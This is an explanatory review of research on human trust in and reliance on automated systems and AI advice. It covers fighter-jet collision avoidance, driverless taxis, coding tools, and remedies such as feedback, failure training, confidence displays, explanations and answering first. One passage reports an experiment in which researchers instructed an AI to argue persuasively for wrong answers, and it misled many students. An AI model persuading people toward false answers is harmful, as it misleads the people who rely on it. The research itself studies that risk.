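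Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about what had shaped their trust. The main influence was the system's ability to avoid false alarms, followed by the pilots' knowledge that it was reliable. It also helped that two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to taking over, and that the system pulls up the way pilots learn to. Unlike ordinary pilots, these pilots had seen the system work many times.

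In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report first-year results from a planned four-year study of F-16 pilots in regular service. The pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately, while keeping what the researchers call a healthy scepticism. Reports of lives saved had helped, and pilots tended to blame faults on the hardware, which may have protected the system's reputation.

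Few of these pilots can have learned from personal experience that the system saves lives, because by 2016 it was on more than 600 F-16s and had three confirmed saves. Its good reputation therefore depended on pilots hearing about the saves as well as on the saves themselves. The total has since grown to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

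The technology acceptance model also seems to fit these pilots. Richardson, Truong and Choi (2019), in *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, surveyed 142 F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful the pilots thought the system was and how they used it. But both measures came from the same survey, so a tendency to answer consistently may have inflated the link. Records of how often pilots switch the system off would be better evidence.

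In this case, widespread use probably came before widespread trust. The Air Force installed the system despite a history of resistance, and even pilots who doubted it had reason to leave it on, because it rarely interfered and required no effort from them. A pilot who thinks it has only a 50% chance of working in an emergency is still better off with it on, as long as it does no harm the rest of the time. Too much trust may be a greater danger than too little. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively, and they could use the arrows to see how close they are to the limit.

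### Why ride counts and opinion polls can disagree about driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi usually can't take over the driving, so passengers decide whether to rely on it before the ride. Ride counts cover only people who choose to ride, so a rise in rides doesn't necessarily mean that trust has grown among the wider public, which opinion polls measure.

In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 10% are willing to use a driverless taxi, and each of them takes one ride a week. The company sells 100,000 rides a week, although a poll would find that 90% of adults wouldn't get in. If the company doubled its fleet and cut the average wait from 12 minutes to 5, the same people might ride twice a week. Rides would double without any change in safety or in anyone's trust.

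AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) combined nationally representative surveys from 2019 to 2025 on Americans' attitudes to vehicle automation. If a household had answered in several years, the researchers kept only one of its responses, chosen at random. Polls like these can show whether public opinion has shifted, but not whether people change their minds after their first ride.

Studies that follow individuals suggest that better systems do win wider use. In one, 30 people drove on a German motorway in a Mercedes that can drive itself but may ask the driver to take over. Their trust and acceptance rose significantly after this first experience. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes another study, in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply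 after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. In a third study, people who took eight four-minute trips in an autonomous vehicle reported more trust than people who took four eight-minute trips, so the number of trips seems to matter more than the time spent in the car.

If taxi passengers respond in the same way, their trust may be as much a result of riding as a reason for it. A cheap introductory fare could then raise trust even if the car didn't improve. But people who volunteer for such studies are probably less afraid than those who refuse, and a driver who can brake takes less of a risk than a passenger who can't. Research in driverless taxis is also recent. Wang (2024) describes a study in commercial driverless taxis as the first on-road study to use real, fully driverless vehicles.

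Passengers also have difficulty judging safety, the most important kind of performance, from their own rides. Suppose human-driven taxis have one injury crash in 100,000 rides and driverless ones have one in 500,000. Someone who takes 100 rides has about a 0.1% chance of being in such a crash with human drivers and a 0.02% chance in driverless taxis. Almost no one would experience a crash either way, but passengers would notice whether the car brakes smoothly or hesitates at junctions. Earlier research that Wang cites found that people's attitudes also depend on how closely a car's driving style matches their own. A company could therefore make its cars much safer without passengers noticing, while changes to driving style could make passengers feel safer even if the crash rate stayed the same.

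A company could test how much safety matters to passengers by offering them a driverless taxi or a human driver at the same fare and wait, and showing the driverless cars' safety records to only some of them. If the passengers who saw the records chose the driverless taxi more often than the others did, the difference would come from their beliefs about its safety, not from price or convenience.

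### Using code from a tool one doesn't trust

Programmers can make good use of an AI tool that they don't trust very much, because they can test the code it writes before using it. Taxi passengers can't inspect a ride before taking it.

Suppose a tool writes a piece of code that would take a programmer 20 minutes to write by hand. She checks it, keeps it if it is right, and otherwise throws it away and writes her own. The average time she saves is:

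chance that the code is right × 20 minutes − time spent checking

| | Checking takes 5 minutes | Checking takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right 60% of the time | 7 minutes saved | 3 minutes lost |
| Tool is right 90% of the time | 13 minutes saved | 3 minutes saved |

If checking is quick, she should use even the worse tool, although she would be right not to trust its code. A better tool would save her more time but wouldn't change her decision. If checking is slow, the same improvement would turn a tool she should avoid into one worth using. Performance may therefore affect adoption most where checking is slow or difficult. The example assumes that her checks catch every error, but the programmers in the experiment on silent defects often missed the defects.

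Employers may also require people to use a system, as with the warehouse workers who must follow a routing program. Even without an order, a programmer may have little choice if colleagues who use AI set the pace for the whole team. These pressures could hide the effect of distrust in surveys that record only whether people use AI.

In the review records described earlier, reviewers increasingly approved AI agents' code. This trend is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect trust, better code or a lack of time. The students who relied heavily on AI they distrusted are a clearer example of use without trust, since they had few alternatives.

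Trust and reliance are only weakly correlated in the laboratory. The correlation could be even weaker among programmers who have to use a particular tool, but it might be stronger among those who pay for their own and can cancel at any time. A survey could test this by asking programmers who chose the tool, who pays for it and whether they also use it on personal projects. If people who distrust a tool use it at work but not on personal projects, the employer's rules or deadlines probably explain more of their use than the tool's performance does.

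## Can people learn to rely on a system only as much as it deserves?

A user's trust can match a system's reliability and still lead to avoidable errors. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases and an aid is right in 90%. If she follows the aid in a random 90% of cases, to match its reliability, she will be right in 89% of all cases (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80%). If she always follows it, she will be right in 90%. Following it at random in any smaller share of cases is less accurate, because she has only an 80% chance of being right when she decides for herself.

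To do better than the aid, she has to tell its good advice from its bad. In a task with two possible answers, and with unrelated errors, 100 cases would divide like this:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

She and the aid disagree in 26 cases. If she always knew which of them was right, she would get 98 cases right. More realistically, she might keep her own answer in 4 of the 8 cases where only she is right, and switch to the aid's answer in 15 of the 18 where only it is right. She would then get 91 right, one more than if she always followed the aid. Keeping a right answer and switching from a wrong one are different skills and need separate scores. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses such scores in an experiment on advice from several AI systems. A person can raise either score at the expense of the other just by following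 the advice more or less often.

People often make worse decisions by choosing when to follow a system's advice than they would by always following it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, so they could tell the two apart a little. But because right advice was three times as common, rejecting advice would have improved their accuracy only if they had rejected wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. They made the right decision in 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how the AI presented its advice, compared with the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with it.

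### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by a medium to large margin (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For someone who cared only about the performance measured, using the better of the two alone would therefore, on average, have worked better than combining them.

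The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
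|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation, which seems plausible, is that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. If people's errors in the hotel task were unrelated to the AI's, only the person would be right in about 15 of every 100 cases. But someone who scores 55% on a task with two answers is mostly guessing, so many of those right answers would be luck, and she would have no way to know which ones to keep.

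The finding may not apply to every way of working with AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The AI systems also date from mid-2023 or earlier. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, combinations that do worse than the AI alone should now be more common.

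### Does feedback help?

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026, first posted December 2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. The table compares the human and AI together with the better of the two alone.

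| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

With feedback, the combinations did better by an estimated 0.34 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). Among studies with explanations, the estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), but only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. The most certain result in the table is the loss when people had explanations but no feedback, while both positive averages could be due to chance.

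The reanalysis compares different studies, and none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally, so something other than feedback may explain the better results. For example, feedback is easiest to give on tasks with clear answers, and people may do better on such tasks anyway. Berger and colleagues checked each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and feedback was still associated with better results, but they couldn't check factors that nobody had recorded.

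Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, did assign feedback at random. In their third experiment, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from an AI on five of them. Some discussed each of the five with the AI, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. The fifth was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of these students it persuaded.

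| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, they were much more likely to believe an assistant that had been right, but without feedback the assistant's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated an assistant that had always been right as making fewer errors than one that had always been wrong, but on the last question they followed the two about equally often (90% and 89%).

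Feedback taught these students which assistant to believe, but not which of its answers. The AI misled the most students when it had a perfect record and they knew it. Some trust was reasonable, since the AI had been right four times out of four. But feedback about a system's record mainly helps people decide how much to trust it overall, which can't protect them from a good system's occasional errors.

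People's own knowledge may protect them better. On the first question in the first two experiments, before the AI had a track record, the AI changed the minds of 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt sure of their answers to those questions. On questions where they were unsure, the AI was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right.

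Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or not at all, so researchers have tried several remedies that don't depend on feedback after every decision.

### Seeing the system fail in training

One approach is to let people see a system fail before they depend on it. A general warning that the system can make mistakes is easy to forget, but experiencing a failure gives people a reason to keep checking.

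Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

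When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned about as much from a single failure as the second had from training. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

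The training didn't protect students from a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid fail to raise an alarm watched the equipment more closely when the aid was silent, but they didn't check its diagnoses any more carefully. Trainers would therefore need to demonstrate each important kind of failure.

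Experiencing the right kind of failure does seem to help. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students a similar task. Half saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen one (20.4%). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* was pessimistic about training in general, but exposure to failures may be an exception.

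Students who experienced the early failure also checked correct diagnoses more thoroughly, looking at 97% of the readings they needed to confirm one, compared with 92% in the other group. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as thoroughly, so renewed trust doesn't have to make people careless. Their checks didn't take significantly longer, either. But a two-hour session can't show whether the habit would last through months of reliable service.

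This remedy requires something to check the advice against. The students could look up readings that showed whether a diagnosis was right, so a habit of checking let them reject bad advice without rejecting good advice. Checking still failed sometimes. Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading they needed, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have nothing to check its answers against, and remembering past failures would then only make them doubt all of its answers.

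### Showing the system's confidence

Unlike training, a confidence display gives the person information about the case at hand. The aid in the opening example might be confident in 80 cases out of 100, and be right 98% of the time in those cases and 58% of the time in the other 20. It would still be right 90% of the time overall. If the person is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case, she will be right about 94% of the time if she follows the aid when it is confident and uses her own judgement otherwise.

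More than half of the advice she rejects under this strategy is right, and the strategy helps only if she is more accurate than the aid on the cases that are difficult for the aid. If she is also right on only 58% of those cases, the display does not improve her accuracy.

Experiments on showing people an AI's confidence have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed right advice more and wrong advice less, a significant improvement. But Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation, even when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between experiments with and without confidence displays.

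People notice how confident a system is. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research showing that hedged wording can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, though this depends on the exact phrase. But Steyvers and colleagues found that people who doubt an answer may have no better one.

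### Explaining the advice

Explanations are supposed to let people spot faulty reasoning. A doctor who learns that a program based its diagnosis on a smudge in the corner of an X-ray can reject that diagnosis and go on using the program for other patients. This works only if wrong advice comes with worse explanations than correct advice does, and users notice the difference.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested the effects of giving explanations and of showing more of the AI's verdicts. The AI judged each price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. Some participants saw all three verdicts, while others saw only the one based on both. The table shows the two comparisons separately, although they involve the same people.

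| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With an explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| All three verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations increased the share of right decisions by about three percentage points because people followed more of the right advice. There was no sign that people became better at rejecting wrong advice. Showing all three verdicts made people follow more of both the right and the wrong advice. This did not make decisions worse overall with an AI that was right 75% of the time. If it had the same effects with an AI that was right half the time, people would make slightly worse decisions.

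The extra verdicts increased reliance only when the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Participants seem to have taken this agreement as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. In most real systems, agreement between two sources probably is a good sign, so their reaction was understandable. More surprisingly, participants didn't become more cautious when the verdicts conflicted.

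Other recent results are also discouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered on their own, then saw the AI's prediction, then explanations. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate. Text explanations also had no significant effect in *Engaging with AI*. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

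An AI's arguments can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Jones and colleagues had some of their students discuss questions with an AI and showed others only a single line stating its answer. The AI's answer to the last question was always wrong, and 42% of the students who had discussed it with the AI accepted it, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line. The AI was trying to persuade the students, so an ordinary explanation would probably mislead fewer people.

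Explanations may be more useful when they make an answer easier to check. One study described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* found that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. This would also fit the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, in which explanations were associated with good results only when people also received feedback. Someone who learns the right answer after each case can work out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes.

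### Making people answer first

People may also fail to use explanations because they don't think about them. Accepting an answer that is already on the screen takes less effort than working one out. Designers can add a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice.

Buçinca and colleagues tried three of these. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. An AI that was right 75% of the time suggested what to replace. Some participants had to answer before they saw its suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them. It shows how often the 199 participants picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row is a rough calculation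 from the other two.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time if they were forced to think, compared with 64% if they saw the suggestion straight away. But overall accuracy was almost the same, apparently because people who were forced to think also made less use of the AI's right answers. Forcing is therefore the better choice when following a wrong suggestion is worse than missing a right one, as may be the case with a drug dose. For everyday tasks, it may only slow people down.

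Even with forcing, people got only 27% of questions right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Those who answered before seeing the suggestion had presumably started with about as many right answers as the people without AI, so many of them must have given up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they trusted and liked most. A company that chose a design by customer preference might therefore pick the one that misled customers most.

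Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. That is true of their strictest measure, which required participants to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on this measure, while the others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at choosing the right ingredient to remove.

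Answering first can also make people too attached to their own view. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer lowered the odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. This helps confident people keep a right answer, but it also makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests such steps in AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can make people work harder and perform worse.

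### Taking the choice away from the user

With all of these remedies, a person still has to decide which advice to accept. Another option is to collect independent answers from people and AI systems and combine them with a formula. In an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The doctors and AI systems tended to make different errors, which cancelled out. But the doctors still have to make a full diagnosis themselves, so this use of AI saves them no time.

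Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing up the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments they found had tried this. On average, the human and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but this result rests on four effect sizes and could easily be due to chance. Users would not have to judge each piece of advice under such a division, but someone would still have to find out which parts of the job the AI does better, and check again whenever the system changed.
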